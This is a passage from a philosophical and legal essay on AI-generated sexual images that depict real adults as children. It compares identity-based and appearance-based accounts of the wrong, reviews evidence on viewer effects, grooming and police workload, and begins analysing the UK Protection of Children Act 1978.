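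De-aging also makes it more certain that the person shown would object to the image. Some adults might not mind a sexual deepfake of themselves, but very few would accept one that showed them as a nine-year-old. On de Ruiter's account, this strengthens the judgement that the image is wrong. It doesn't obviously make the wrong greater, because people can be equally certain to object to two things when one is much worse than the other.

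Few adults would agree to a realistic sexual image of themselves as a child, but suppose an actress gave free and informed consent to one. She would have waived her own complaint, and if only her identity mattered, nothing would be wrong with the image. Many people will think that something still is. If they are right, she cannot waive every objection to the image.

### The adult now and the child then

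When someone makes a sexual abuse image that shows a real woman as a child, it is not obvious whether the person wronged is the woman or the child shown, or whether the two are separate people.

The simplest view is that only the adult has a complaint. She is alive now, can refuse consent, and will have to deal with the picture. Nothing anyone does today can affect the child she was at ten. Laws on intimate images of adults generally start from this view, since they ask whether the person shown consented.

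This seems correct for the singer in case 1. The maker used photographs of her as an adult and invented the child in the result. He certainly lied about her childhood, but nothing in the picture came from her as a child.

The view fits the former child actor less well. If somebody publishes a 40-year-old woman's childhood diary, she is the one embarrassed, but part of the wrong is that a child wrote it believing nobody would read it. Similarly, the actor was filmed as a child for a family comedy, and someone has used those pictures in a way she could not have understood at the time. Only the adult can make the complaint, but she makes it partly on behalf of the child she was. This is a moral difference between cases 1 and 2, even though a viewer could not tell the two images apart.

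The separation between adult and child may make little sense to survivors. Some who responded to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said they felt stuck at the age they were when the images were taken. The original offence was against a child, and every new picture makes further use of the images that offence produced. In these cases the wrongs to the adult and to the child are both serious, and neither depends on a philosophical theory of how people persist through time.

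If Olivia was about eight when police rescued her in 2013, she turned 18 in about 2023. Someone with a model of her could have made one image the day before her 18th birthday and an identical one the day after. The first would have shown a person who was still a child, and the second an adult. That difference might matter to a prosecutor, depending on how the law defines a minor, but it is hard to see why it should matter to Olivia.

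## Harm from depicting a child, whoever the person is

Anyone who saw those two images of Olivia would see the same child in both. Many people think sexual images of children are harmful for reasons that don't depend on who the child is, whether she has since grown up or whether she exists at all. On this view, a realistic image can affect the people who look at it, the children they may show it to and the police who have to deal with it.

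Unlike the identity argument, the appearance argument explains why a de-aged image of the singer is worse than an ordinary deepfake and why her consent would not make it acceptable. The image has effects that an ordinary deepfake lacks, and those effects fall on other people. But these causal claims need evidence, and there is little evidence about AI images in particular.

The argument also needs a way to tell whether a picture shows a child. In *Child Pornography in the Digital Age*, the philosopher Benn considers that a picture might count either because a real child was in front of the camera or because viewers take the figure for a child. She points out that software can now make an 18-year-old look ten, or make a photograph of a real child look like a drawing, so nobody can work out a picture's origin from its appearance. She concludes that we have to look at how viewers see it. This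 is also difficult, because no list of physical features settles who looks like a child, so the viewer must decide.

Viewers are most likely to disagree about the young-looking adult in case 6. Benn's example is pornography marketed as "barely legal". The label identifies the performers as adults while drawing attention to how young they look.

### Effects on the viewer

Ó Ciardha and colleagues (2025) argue that AI CSAM can lead viewers towards abuse. Their review contains no new data, but uses earlier research, charity and industry reports and news stories to describe seven kinds of harm. Some of these, such as teenagers making images of classmates, concern real children and so fit the identity argument better.

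The review relies on a model by the psychologist Michael Seto to explain the effects on viewers. The model separates the motives for sexual offending, such as a sexual interest in children, from factors that make it easier to act on them, such as poor self-control, alcohol or a lack of supervision. Under this model, AI images can be dangerous by reinforcing an existing sexual interest in children, even if they don't create one. They can supply material that matches a person's fantasies, and people can make them in private with little fear of detection.

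Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe two ways in which AI-generated CSAM might draw someone into offending. A heavy user of lawful pornography may become used to it and look for more extreme material, eventually including images of children. Someone who has long had a sexual interest in children, but has held back out of conscience or fear of the law, may start offending because synthetic images seem safe. The evidence for the first comes from studies of CSAM users, some of whom had moved on from other pornography. Such studies can't show how many people watched the same pornography and never moved on to CSAM.

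AI images might also make abuse seem normal. Research suggests that CSAM users seldom claim abuse is good and more often tell themselves that viewing the material does little harm. This is easier to believe when a picture seems to have no victim. The review cites a 2024 survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, in which 40% of UK adults either thought AI CSAM was legal or were unsure. The survey is good evidence of confusion about the law, but it doesn't show that this leads anyone to offend.

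The review acknowledges that evidence of a direct link between beliefs that minimise harm and the risk of offending is "scant". This seriously weakens the argument about normalisation, which depends on that link. Yet the review concludes that AI CSAM actively facilitates harm and denies that the case rests on speculation. The earlier sections, which often use "may" and "risk", support a more modest claim.

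Lawmakers faced the same gap in evidence long before image generators existed. *Criminalising Fabricated Images of Child Pornography* (Ost, 2010) examines a UK ban on possessing sexual images of children that do not look like photographs, such as drawings and cartoons. When the government consulted on the ban in 2007, it said it was "unaware of any specific research" into whether viewing such images led to offences against children. It relied instead on the opinion of police and children's organisations.

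If these effects are real, they should extend to a de-aged singer, since a viewer can respond to the figure as a ten-year-old without knowing whose face it has. They extend less clearly to case 6. Sexual interest in a 25-year-old who could pass for 17 is hard to distinguish from sexual interest in adults, so there may be nothing for the picture to reinforce. Whether the picture makes abuse seem normal depends on how it is presented. A caption that says she is fourteen might make it harmful where a truthful caption would not.

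Benn describes a similar effect of context, in which an innocent family photograph can become a sexual image when someone adds it to a pornographic collection. Her explanation draws on the philosopher Michael Rea, who defines pornography partly by how most of the intended audience can be expected to treat it. The same reasoning could apply to age, so that a photograph of a young-looking adult might count as an image of a child on one website but not on another.

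### Surveys of people who search for abuse material

The most direct evidence about viewers comes from an anonymous survey by Protect Children, a Finnish non-profit. People come across the survey while searching for CSAM on the dark web. It began collecting answers in December 2020 and has since had more than 15,000 respondents, according to WeProtect Global Alliance's *Many abusers contact children online*. The researchers wanted to reach people the police had not caught. Their report argues that earlier research was often biased because it focused on convicted and known offenders, as an interviewer notes in SafeToNet Foundation's *CSAM Users in the Dark Web*.

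An early analysis covered more than 5,000 people, according to the Irish Examiner's *A third of online child sex abuse viewers try to directly contact a child*. In Protect Children's published figures, 44% of users said they had thought about seeking direct contact with a child online after watching CSAM, and 37% said they had sought it. The figures also show that 52% had felt afraid that viewing might lead them to commit sexual acts against a child.

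*Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online* (Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues, 2022), a peer-reviewed study, analysed 1,546 survey responses. Of the respondents, 42% had sought direct contact with children after viewing CSAM, and 58% had been afraid that viewing might lead to sexual acts with a child or adult. People who viewed CSAM more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to have sought contact. These results resemble the earlier ones, but both come from the same survey, so they do not independently confirm each other.

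In the 2022 study alone, about 650 people (42%) told researchers that they had tried to contact a child. Whatever explains these numbers, they are a strong reason to treat people who search for CSAM as a possible danger to children.

The survey is much weaker evidence that the images caused the contact. The Irish Examiner wrote that respondents had tried to contact children "as a result of" what they watched, but the published figures show only that they did so after watching. Someone with a strong sexual interest in children might both look for images and approach children because of that interest, and would probably view more images than others. This would link frequent viewing to contact even if the images had no effect. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a comparison group of people with similar interests who did not view CSAM, which a survey of people searching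 for CSAM cannot provide.

The University of Eastern Finland's *Use of child sexual abuse material is often associated with other forms of violence* reports a later analysis of 2,384 responses. Respondents who had been charged with a sexual offence were more likely than the others to have a background in other violent crime. They were also more often in contact with children or trying to lure them into contact. This makes the causal reading harder still, because viewing CSAM is only one of several things that might distinguish the people who approach children.

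Respondents also chose whether to answer. Protect Children calls the survey "Help us to help you" and uses it to develop a self-help programme, so it may attract people who are worried about their behaviour, perhaps because they have already come close to abusing a child. Others may not have reported contact with children because they feared the police, even though the survey was anonymous. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the 42% cannot be applied to everyone who views CSAM.

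The survey is even less informative about AI imagery. Insoll and colleagues published their study in March 2022, more than a year before the IWF first reported on AI abuse imagery, so respondents were almost certainly describing recordings of real children. Synthetic images might have the same effect on viewers, a weaker one because viewers know that nobody abused the child shown, or a stronger one because users can make exactly what they want.

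People may make de-aged images of celebrities for different reasons. Some may be attracted to children and use a famous face because plenty of pictures are available. Others may be obsessed with the celebrity or want to shock other users. An obvious worry is that the images reinforce the first group's sexual interest in children. This is less obvious for the others, though the images might lead them towards an interest they did not have before. None of the surveys asked about this. Researchers could spend several years following people who view different kinds of material, but they couldn't ethically or legally assign anyone to view it, so even a good study would leave some doubt about cause.

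### Use in grooming

Grooming means winning a child's trust in order to abuse them. An abuser may show a child sexual images to make sex seem ordinary or to suggest that other children take part. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Virtual victims*, the US Congress found that paedophiles might use computer-generated images to encourage children to take part in sexual activity, and gave this as a reason for restricting them. This harm does not depend on anyone recognising the person depicted, because the child only has to believe that the image shows another child.

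There is some evidence that abusers use pornography to groom children. Ost cites a 1995 study in which 14% of the child sex abusers interviewed said they used pornography when developing ways to approach children. But no respondent to the UK government's 2007 consultation produced evidence of abusers grooming children with fabricated images alone. Police tended to find such images alongside indecent photographs of real children, which abusers could also use for grooming.

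Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite more recent reports, from a charity and an online-safety company, of offenders using AI images to desensitise or threaten children. Their firmest figure is that, among reports of financial sexual extortion in which analysts could identify the offender's tactics, 11% involved threats with fabricated sexual imagery of the child. These threats work because the picture shows the child the offender is threatening. They are a strong reason to worry about fake images of real children, but we can learn little from them about a fake image of a singer.

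Grooming is a weak argument against images of young-looking adults in particular. An abuser can show a child any pornography, including films of adults who look forty, and showing it to a child is always harmful. A young-looking performer adds to the danger only if the child thinks she is about their own age.

### Investigators' time

Police who examine abuse images often try to find the child in them, and a realistic AI image of an unknown child gives them the same reason to search as a photograph would. Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that checking whether such images are real takes time and specialist skill, which delays help for children who are being abused now. They don't estimate how much time is lost, and their evidence is mainly warnings from organisations and researchers who know the work. Those warnings are a reason to take the problem seriously, but they don't show how large it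 is.

An officer who expects many fakes may also dismiss a photograph of a real child as fake. Offenders can use AI to alter a genuine abuse image, which may remove details that would have shown investigators where the child was.

Labels would help, but technology companies do not always include them when they report suspected abuse material to the US clearing house. Some companies label an image as AI-generated only when they are very confident or when their own service produced it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues think this caution is partly understandable, because a wrong label could cause police to overlook a child in immediate danger.

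A de-aged image can waste police time, and the amount depends on whose face it shows. If an officer recognises a film star, the search can end quickly. A less famous woman made to look nine appears to be an unknown girl, and police could search for that girl for months without success because the woman is an adult. A former child actor's face matches old film stills, so investigators might conclude that somebody abused the actor during filming and open an inquiry into a crime that never happened. A new image of a known victim such as Olivia could lead police to believe that her abuse went on for longer than they had thought, or that they had missed another offender.

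This argument rests on uncertainty, not on the image's effect on viewers. It can apply to collectors as well as police, because a collector who can't tell whether a picture is synthetic has little basis for assuming that it is. Ost argues that someone who keeps fabricated images from the internet takes the risk that they show a real child or real abuse, and is to blame for taking it.

The same reasoning applies to case 6 when nobody knows where the picture came from. A photograph of an unidentified woman who might be sixteen could lead police to search for her, and a collector who keeps many such photographs risks having some of real sixteen-year-olds. This objection no longer applies if the producer has proof that she was 25, because her age is then not in doubt.

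### Whether synthetic images replace real ones

Some people argue that synthetic images could reduce harm to children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues summarise work from 2018, before the current generators existed, in which the philosophers Moen and Sterri suggested that sexual material made without any real child may not be harmful in itself. They also thought it might prevent offences by giving some people with a sexual interest in children an outlet. When Parliament debated the ban on non-photographic images in 2009, the British MP Jenny Willott said that if such images acted as a release, banning them could increase the danger to children.

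The substitution claim can mean that synthetic images replace acts of abuse, or that they replace recordings of abuse. The evidence for the first comes mainly from a few population studies, including one of the Czech Republic by Diamond and colleagues (2011). These studies suggest that wider access to pornography, including CSAM, may be associated with lower rates of sexual offences, including child abuse. But a country that changes its pornography laws usually changes in other ways too, and any of those changes could affect how often people commit or report sexual crimes.

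If the claim concerns recordings, it means that people who can get convincing synthetic images will stop seeking real ones, so producers will have less reason to abuse children. Synthetic images could also have the opposite effect. Ost discusses Wasserman's (1998) argument that trade in virtual images sustains the market that pays for all such material, and replies that nobody had shown that demand for fabricated images leads to more images of real abuse. Synthetic images did not seem to have replaced many real ones by 2025, when AI stills were a tiny share of the criminal images in the IWF's totals.

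Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject the substitution claim because some generators were trained on real abuse material and some AI CSAM uses images of real children. Much of it is therefore not the victimless product that Moen and Sterri had in mind. They also argue that users can make material more extreme than anything they could otherwise find. Defenders of substitution sometimes compare it to prescribing drugs to addicts, but nobody limits or supervises the private use of a generator as a clinic does with prescribed drugs.

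These are good objections to AI CSAM as it exists. They are less decisive against the narrower claim that some carefully made material might help some people. The review accepts that a controlled form of synthetic material, distinct from AI CSAM and not made from depictions of real children, might have a role for certain individuals, subject to strict ethical and scientific standards.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues question the population studies for not being controlled experiments, but they support their concern about escalation with the dark web survey, which isn't one either. A consistent reader should doubt both, which leaves the two sides disagreeing about who has to prove their case. Ó Ciardha and colleagues place the burden on anyone who claims that the images are harmless, presumably because children will suffer if that claim is wrong. Ost follows John Stuart Mill in thinking that the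 state may restrict liberty only to prevent harm to others, and wants proof of harm before the criminal law punishes private possession.

This dispute has limited bearing on de-aged celebrities. Even if synthetic images did prevent abuse, a wholly synthetic child would serve the purpose without involving the singer, so the substitution argument gives no reason to use her face. Case 5 is the only one of the first five cases that the argument could even begin to defend.

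Case 6, lawful sexual images of consenting adults who look young, complicates the arguments on both sides of the debate. If sexual images provide an outlet that prevents offences, these images might already do so, and there would be less need for synthetic images of children. If sexual images lead people to worse material, these images might be part of the problem. No one has shown that they have either effect.

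### Objections that do not depend on later offences

Someone might think that a sexual image of a child is wrong even if it never leads to another offence. *Virtual child pornography and utilitarianism* (Sandin, 2004) explains why this view is difficult for utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on well-being. They usually object to CSAM because producers harm children in making it, but this objection does not apply when no child is involved. A utilitarian could accept that virtual images are not wrong, give up utilitarianism, or find a way around the problem. Sandin attempts the third option.

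The objection that producing the material involves abusing a child still applies to an image of a survivor made from the record of her abuse, but not to an image of a singer made from concert photographs. A utilitarian can count the singer's distress, but then her childlike appearance in the image matters only because it makes that distress worse.

Other writers appeal to disgust. Most people find it revolting that such images exist, even in private files they will never see. Ost draws on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg to analyse this reaction, which he called the problem of "bare knowledge". People who feel this disgust, however deeply, are usually not victims of the person who has the picture. They are upset because the images offend their moral principles and their regard for children. Ost concludes that such disgust can't justify a ban on private possession unless the law may enforce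 morality for its own sake, which she rejects. She allows a possible exception for people who were abused as children, since they may feel personally wronged.

Al-Alosi, writing about fictional material, finds that offence and morality are a stronger basis for a ban than harm, though still a problematic one. She and Ost broadly agree that the harm principle only weakly supports a ban on possessing wholly invented images. They disagree about whether the state may prohibit something mainly because it is immoral.

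Learning the person's real age also affects a viewer's disgust differently in cases 1 and 6. A viewer who is disgusted by a photograph of someone he takes for a fifteen-year-old girl will probably feel less disgust on learning that she is 25, because he now sees an adult who looks young. Learning that a figure who looks ten has the face of a 34-year-old singer does not have this effect, because the picture still shows a child.

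Another argument is that a sexual image of a child treats children as objects for adult use, and that people who make or share it spread that attitude, even if nobody can trace a particular crime to it. Ost finds this a persuasive reason to ban the creation and distribution of fabricated images, including those that show no real child. She finds it much less persuasive for possession, because someone who keeps a picture to himself does not spread the attitude. Eneman, Gillespie and Stahl (2009), in *Criminalising Fantasies*, give less weight to the possessor's privacy, which they say can be balanced against other rights, such as a child's right not to be exploited.

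Ost supports criminalising possession when the image shows a real, recognisable child, because that child may suffer from it. This reason does not clearly apply to de-aged adults. It may apply to the former child actor in case 2, who was once the child in the picture. The singer in case 1 is also real and recognisable, but the child in the picture is invented.

Levy (2002), in *Virtual child pornography*, finds the evidence that virtual images harm actual children "at best, inconclusive". He objects instead that sexual images of children, real or virtual, necessarily make inequality erotic, because a child and an adult are not equals. He argues that this contributes to the subordination of women in a society that already treats them as inferior to men. His argument resembles the feminist theory of Catharine MacKinnon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives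 on Sex Markets*, she holds that sexuality as we know it makes male dominance and female submission erotic.

The argument that sexual images of children harm women applies unusually directly to de-aged celebrities. The woman in the source photographs may be rich, admired and able to refuse, and the maker has replaced her with a girl who has none of that power.

Levy's argument can also apply to case 6, but only to some images. A film that sells an adult performer's youth and inexperience makes inequality erotic, even if everyone knows that she is 25, whereas a film that shows the same woman as an adult among equals does not. But much pornography with performers who look thirty also makes inequality erotic, so anyone who relies on this argument alone will also have to condemn many images of people who don't look like children.

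## Whether identity, appearance or both make the image wrong

The identity argument does not cover an image of a child who never existed, and the appearance argument does not cover a sexual deepfake of the singer at her real age. People who accept parts of both arguments can combine them in several ways and reach different verdicts on the same picture.

### Five positions

The images considered here are all sexual and realistic. An image has the identity feature if its maker used a real person's likeness without that person's valid consent, which a child can never give. It has the appearance feature if an ordinary viewer would think the figure was a child.

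- Identity only: an image is wrong if it has the identity feature, and otherwise it is not.
- Appearance only: an image is wrong if it has the appearance feature, and otherwise it is not.
- Either: one feature is enough to make an image wrong.
- Both: an image is wrong only if it has both features.
- Two wrongs: each feature is a separate wrong, with its own reasons and its own people to complain, so an image with both features carries two.

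The "either" and "two-wrongs" positions condemn the same images but differ in what they imply about them. Someone who says only that one feature is enough to make an image wrong hasn't said whether the image of the singer as a ten-year-old is worse than an ordinary deepfake of her, or what her consent would change.

Few philosophers hold a pure version of any of these views. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, comes close to the identity-only view. She argues that anyone who makes pornography from a person's likeness or photograph without consent wrongs that person, whatever viewers later do with it. But she offers this as an account of the depicted person's complaint and leaves room for other objections. Levy is closer to the appearance-only view, because he thinks sexual images of children make inequality erotic whether the child is real or virtual.

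On a narrower version of the identity position, the image is wrong only if the real person is a child. Moen and Sterri (2018) point towards this view in *Pedophilia and Computer-Generated Child Pornography*, where they suggest that material made without a real child may not be harmful in itself. This view alone gives no reason to object to the singer's image, because the maker used only photographs of an adult.

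### Changing one fact at a time

When the image shows the singer as a ten-year-old, the singer has a complaint, and other people may have one too, such as a child to whom an abuser shows the picture. If the figure is made steadily older while everything else stays the same, the other people's complaints weaken. They do not end sharply at 18, because viewers disagree about ages near the line, but they are gone by 30.

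The singer's complaint remains when the figure looks 30, and may even be stronger. Benn thinks that the more an image resembles someone, the stronger that person's claim against its use in pornography, and a figure of 30 looks more like the singer than a figure of ten does. If Benn is right, her complaint strengthens as the figure's apparent age rises from ten to 30, while everyone else's weakens. We would expect this pattern if there were two separate wrongs, but not if there were a single wrong that needed both features.

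The appearance-only and both positions imply that nothing is wrong with the picture of the celebrity at 30. Hardly anyone will accept that about a deepfake that other people can see, but there is more room for disagreement if the maker keeps it entirely secret. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, compares the secret deepfake to trespass, which wrongs a homeowner even if the trespasser damages nothing. Kirkpatrick also considers a deepfake of a rich white man, which is hard to explain as oppression of women, and expects most people to think that the maker still wrongs him. But Kirkpatrick concedes a stalemate with readers who see a private deepfake as a fantasy aided by technology.

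If the figure who looks ten were altered until nobody could connect her with the singer, every objection based on her childlike appearance would remain. Whether the singer would still have a complaint depends on what made the original picture "of" her.

Benn argues that a picture can be of someone either because it looks like them or because it has a material connection to them, having derived from a photograph of them. A photograph of a woman's feet is a photograph of her, even if she could not recognize it. Resemblance without a connection may not be enough. Benn borrows Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has not depicted him. A synthetic child who resembles a real girl by coincidence is a troubling version of the same case, because the girl's classmates will not care how the likeness came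 about.

On this account, the singer could object to a picture made from her photographs even if no viewer could recognise her in it. Benn accepts that some connections are too weak to support an objection. If the maker took the colour of one pixel from your photograph and used it for someone's skin, you probably have no claim. She leaves the exact line to future research.

That line matters for image generators. Benn observes that if the connection never breaks, everyone whose photographs helped to train a generator could object to any pornography it produces. Someone who thinks only identity matters might therefore condemn the image of the wholly synthetic child in case 5 on behalf of the many real children whose photographs contributed to it. But a sexual image of an invented woman of 30 from the same generator contains similar traces of real people, so those traces cannot explain why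 the image of the invented child is worse. Training pictures that record abuse are different, because the children in them have a grievance about their use in training whatever the output looks like. Pfefferkorn, writing about US law, likewise treats an identifiable child and the training data as separate grounds for a ban.

### Verdicts on the six cases

The table assumes that nobody in cases 1 to 4 validly consented, and that the traces of real people in case 5 are too faint to count. The last row adds the singer at 30 for comparison.

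| Case | Identity only | Appearance only | Either | Both | Two wrongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adult celebrity shown as a child | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Two |
| 2. Former child actor shown at the age of the old films | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Two |
| 3. Adult survivor shown as the child in the abuse images | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Two |
| 4. Celebrity who is still a child | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Two |
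| 5. Wholly synthetic child | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | One (appearance) |
| 6. Real adult who looks young | Wrong if she did not consent | Wrong if viewers take her for a child | Wrong if either is true | Wrong only if both are true | None, one or two |
| Comparison: the singer shown at 30 | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | One (identity) |

Cases 1 to 4 cannot settle which position is right, so people can agree completely that images of de-aged celebrities are wrong and still disagree about why. Their reasons lead to different judgments only in the cases of the synthetic child, the young-looking adult and the ordinary deepfake.

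The last column shows how many wrongs each case involves, not how serious they are. Cases 1 and 3 both score two, but an image of a survivor also reuses the record of a crime against her.

The "appearance only" and "either" positions have an awkward result in the case of a young-looking adult who consented. If ordinary viewers mistake her for seventeen, both imply that a picture she chose to make of herself as an adult is wrong. The two-wrongs position has the same problem, but it can be milder, because the second wrong can be slight when her apparent age is doubtful and the effects on others are hard to find.

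### Harder examples

If someone puts a real child's face on an adult performer's body, the image is clearly wrong on grounds of identity, because its maker has wronged the child. He has probably wronged the performer too. Rini and Cohen (2022) point out in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* that the first face-swapped pornography used performers' bodies and actresses' faces without the consent of either.

The verdict based on appearance is much less certain. Benn compares figures with mixed features to the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Similarly, if a picture of a child is changed one feature at a time, no single change marks the point at which it stops being a picture of a child. If viewers judge that the composite shows an adult, then the appearance-only view and the view that requires both identity and appearance imply that pornography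 with a real child's face is acceptable. Defenders of these views could reply that the face determines whether the image appears to show a child, but then an image with an adult's face on a child's body would be acceptable. US states also disagree about images that combine innocent pictures of children with pornography, according to Jason (2025), in *The First Amendment and Child Exploitation*.

A likeness blended from several people is a problem only for the view that identity alone makes the image wrong. Suppose a maker combines the faces of five actresses into one girl of ten, and nobody can recognise any of them. Rini and Cohen argue that a figure assembled from different people has no will of its own and resembles a fictional character, whose wishes the maker supplies. The five women may still have a complaint. For Kirkpatrick, a deepfake is wrong partly because the maker treats someone's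 identity as raw material, and this maker did that to five people. It would be strange if using more people removed the wrong. But a generator trained on billions of pictures blends almost everybody, and not everybody can have a complaint. The identity-only view therefore needs a cut-off, which nobody has proposed. Views that give independent weight to appearance can condemn the picture without one.

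If the wrong depends on using a real person's identity, either alone or together with a childlike appearance, then an image of an actress who consents to being shown as a child is not wrong. Benn avoids this conclusion because she regards the person's consent as necessary but allows that it may not be sufficient. Objections on behalf of other people still apply when the actress consents.

Benn argues that nobody can consent to pornography on another person's behalf, not even a parent, who can consent to a child's surgery. A former child actor who, at 40, agrees to the use of film footage of herself at eight is not obviously a different person from the girl in it, so her consent should count for something. But the girl could not have consented, and growing up may not give the woman the power to consent for her. For anyone who accepts an objection based on appearance, the image is wrong whether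 or not the woman's consent is valid.

After the singer dies, an image can no longer distress her or lose her work, but she may still have authority over her likeness. Most people think they should respect a will even though its author can no longer suffer if they ignore it, and they may feel the same about a refusal to appear in pornography. If Benn is right that a proxy cannot consent to pornography of someone who is unconscious, her heirs could not license the image either. Some people think the dead have no claims. If they also think that identity alone makes the image wrong, or that identity and appearance are both required, they must say that a new image of the singer as a ten-year-old would be wrong the day before she died but acceptable the day after. Objections based on the figure's childlike appearance would apply equally on both days.

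Fictional roles separate the person from the character. Consider a case in which a 28-year-old actress plays a twelve-year-old in a family film, and someone makes a sexual image of the character. The character has no claims, but the actress does if the figure looks like her, because she agreed to play a child, not to be shown in a sexual image. If the figure looks twelve, the image is also wrong because of its appearance. If it looks 28 and wears a school uniform, ordinary viewers will see an adult in costume. Benn lists such clothing among the cultural markers that can make an adult seem like a child, so the uniform may decide a doubtful case, but it does not make a woman of 28 look twelve. When an adult only voices a cartoon child, the actor's face is not in the image, and only the appearance objection could apply.

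A caption may say "she is 25" under a figure who looks 11. Even if that is the real person's age, it does not mean she consented, so her complaint still stands. The caption also does little to change how old the figure looks. An investigator, or a child shown the picture by an abuser, will still see a child. Captions can reasonably decide borderline cases, where viewers are unsure whether the figure is seventeen or twenty. When the figure clearly looks like a child, apparent age has to take priority over stated age, and all five positions can agree on that.

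### Defending the positions that fail

The identity-only view has the strongest defence of the positions that fail. It holds that a wrong must be done to somebody, and on this view the celebrity is the person wronged. It also does not rely on the disputed research on how images affect viewers, which Benn counts as a strength of her own argument. She adds that grooming a child is wrong whether the abuser uses pornography, toys or sweets, so the wrong lies in the grooming. Someone who agrees with all this may find the image of a synthetic child repellent and still say that its maker wronged nobody.

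The reply is that an act can be wrong because of the risk it creates for people nobody can name in advance. A drunk driver who gets home without meeting another car has still done something wrong. The size of the risk from synthetic images is uncertain, so this reply does not refute the identity-only view outright. But that view also implies that depicting the singer at ten and depicting her at 30 are the same wrong, and that the picture of the consenting actress is acceptable. Anyone who does not already doubt that the childlike appearance matters will find these implications hard to accept.

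Someone who thinks only appearance matters could respond to the deepfake of the singer at 30 by saying that their view explains only what is wrong with CSAM as such, and that adult deepfakes are wrong for some other reason. That is a fair answer, but the other reason also applies when the maker shows the singer as a child, so the defender has to accept that the image is wrong in two ways.

The appearance-only view also doesn't easily explain whom the maker has wronged. Benn cites Patridge (2013) for the criticism that Levy explains the wrong of virtual images indirectly, through harm to women, and doesn't show how they wrong children. Levy's argument has a similar gap for the singer, since she is only one of the billions of women it covers. Patridge also discusses Christopher Bartel's more direct claim, from a debate about video games, that virtual depictions of this kind are child pornography,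 which is wrong to consume. Even if the label fits, consuming them may not be wrong for the same reason. If consuming a recording is wrong because of what somebody did to the child in it, that reason doesn't apply where there was no child.

The both position makes most sense as a threshold for the gravest category. One might reserve the harshest punishment for images that exploit a real person and also show a child, and treat everything else more lightly. Ost's view that the law should punish possession when the image shows a real, recognisable child is somewhat similar. As a theory of what is wrong, though, the both position fails more of these tests than any other. It implies that the ordinary deepfake, the synthetic child and the consenting actress involve no wrong, and perhaps that the child's face on an adult body doesn't either.

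The view that either identity or appearance is enough to make the image wrong gives the right verdict in clear cases. That may be all a rule needs, since a moderator has to decide whether to remove a picture, not explain why it is wrong. The view fails only as an explanation, because it can't account for what the actress's consent took away, or what complaint the singer could have that a stranger could not.

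The two-wrongs position can answer both questions and fits all the examples, but it depends on the childlike appearance being a wrong in its own right. The evidence about viewers is patchy, and many people will not share Levy's view of inequality. A reader who rejects these and every other objection to appearance can object only to the use of the person's identity.

### Whether de-aging changes the wrong in kind

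The image of the singer at ten would force her to answer a question about childhood abuse. Neither an image of her at 30 nor one of an invented ten-year-old girl would do that, so the two wrongs are not independent. Rini and Cohen call this kind of forced statement an "illocutionary harm", and they think it occurs even if everyone believes her denial.

Benn's account suggests that de-aging makes a difference of degree at most. She compares the rape of a child with the rape of an adult. Both are wrong because consent is lacking, although the first seems worse. Her reasons why a deepfake of a child is worse are that children can never consent and that adults may owe them special care. Neither applies to a 34-year-old singer, so on this view anything that makes the de-aged picture worse must come mainly from the objections based on appearance.

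But de-aging does change the kind of falsehood told about the singer. Kirkpatrick argues that deepfakes are wrong partly because we have an interest in being the only source of the actions people attribute to us. That fits an ordinary sexual deepfake of the singer better than a de-aged one, which presents her as a victim. Benn makes a related point about defamation, which requires the picture to show someone as depraved or ridiculous. An image of an abused child does neither. The singer's complaint still rests on her lack of consent, but she is now denying that something was done to her rather than that she did something.

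Rini and Cohen describe a deeper change, in which fabricated recordings undermine a person's own memory. In one experiment they cite, people who saw faked video of themselves cheating in a gambling game were willing to sign false confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated. Those people had no particular reason to suspect a fake, whereas the singer knows that her pictures come from a generator and is unlikely to start believing them. A survivor is in more danger because the abuse did happen, and she may have no reliable way to tell a generated image from one taken when she was six.

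## Laws that ask how old the person appears

The main offence in England and Wales depends on how old the person in the image looks. Police therefore don't need to identify the singer to charge someone who made a sexual image of the singer as a ten-year-old. Parliament adopted this rule in 1994, when it extended an Act about indecent photographs to computer-made images. Legislators had early photo-editing software in mind, but their wording also fits image generators.

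### The impression test

Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, it is an offence to make an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, meaning a person under 18. If actual age were the only test, the maker of the singer's image could argue that she is not a child because she is 34.

Section 7(8) of the 1978 Act rules out that reply. If a pseudo-photograph gives the impression that the person shown is a child, a court must treat it as showing a child "for all purposes of this Act". The same is true if the predominant impression is of a child but some of the physical characteristics are an adult's. The Act's definition of a child is expressly subject to this rule, so when the image gives that impression, the singer's real age has no bearing on the charge.

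In *R v Land*, a case from the late 1990s, the Court of Appeal held that jurors could decide for themselves, without expert help, whether an unknown person in a genuine photograph was a child. Their impression was evidence of the person's actual age, and other evidence, such as a passport, could have disproved it. With a pseudo-photograph, the jury has to decide whether the image gives the impression that the person shown is a child.

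The word "predominant" deals with mixed figures, such as a child's face on an adult's body. A jury only has to decide which impression is stronger, not when such a picture stops being of a child, which philosophers may find hard to say. Two juries could disagree about the same composite, and the Act does not list features for them to consider.

The picture also has to look like a photograph. In *Goodland v DPP* (2000), the High Court held that parts of two photographs visibly taped together were not a pseudo-photograph, because nobody would take the result for a single photograph. It added that a photocopy of the same object might be a pseudo-photograph. A realistic AI-generated image has no such visible join, so this limit seldom helps the person who made it.

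### The six cases under the 1978 Act

A court has to decide whether each image is a photograph or pseudo-photograph, whether it is indecent and whether it shows a child. The table assumes that all the images are indecent and realistic.

| Case | Type of image | Covered? | Does the real person's actual age matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adult celebrity shown as a child | Pseudo-photograph | Yes | No |
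| 2. Former child actor shown at the age of the old films | Pseudo-photograph | Yes | No |
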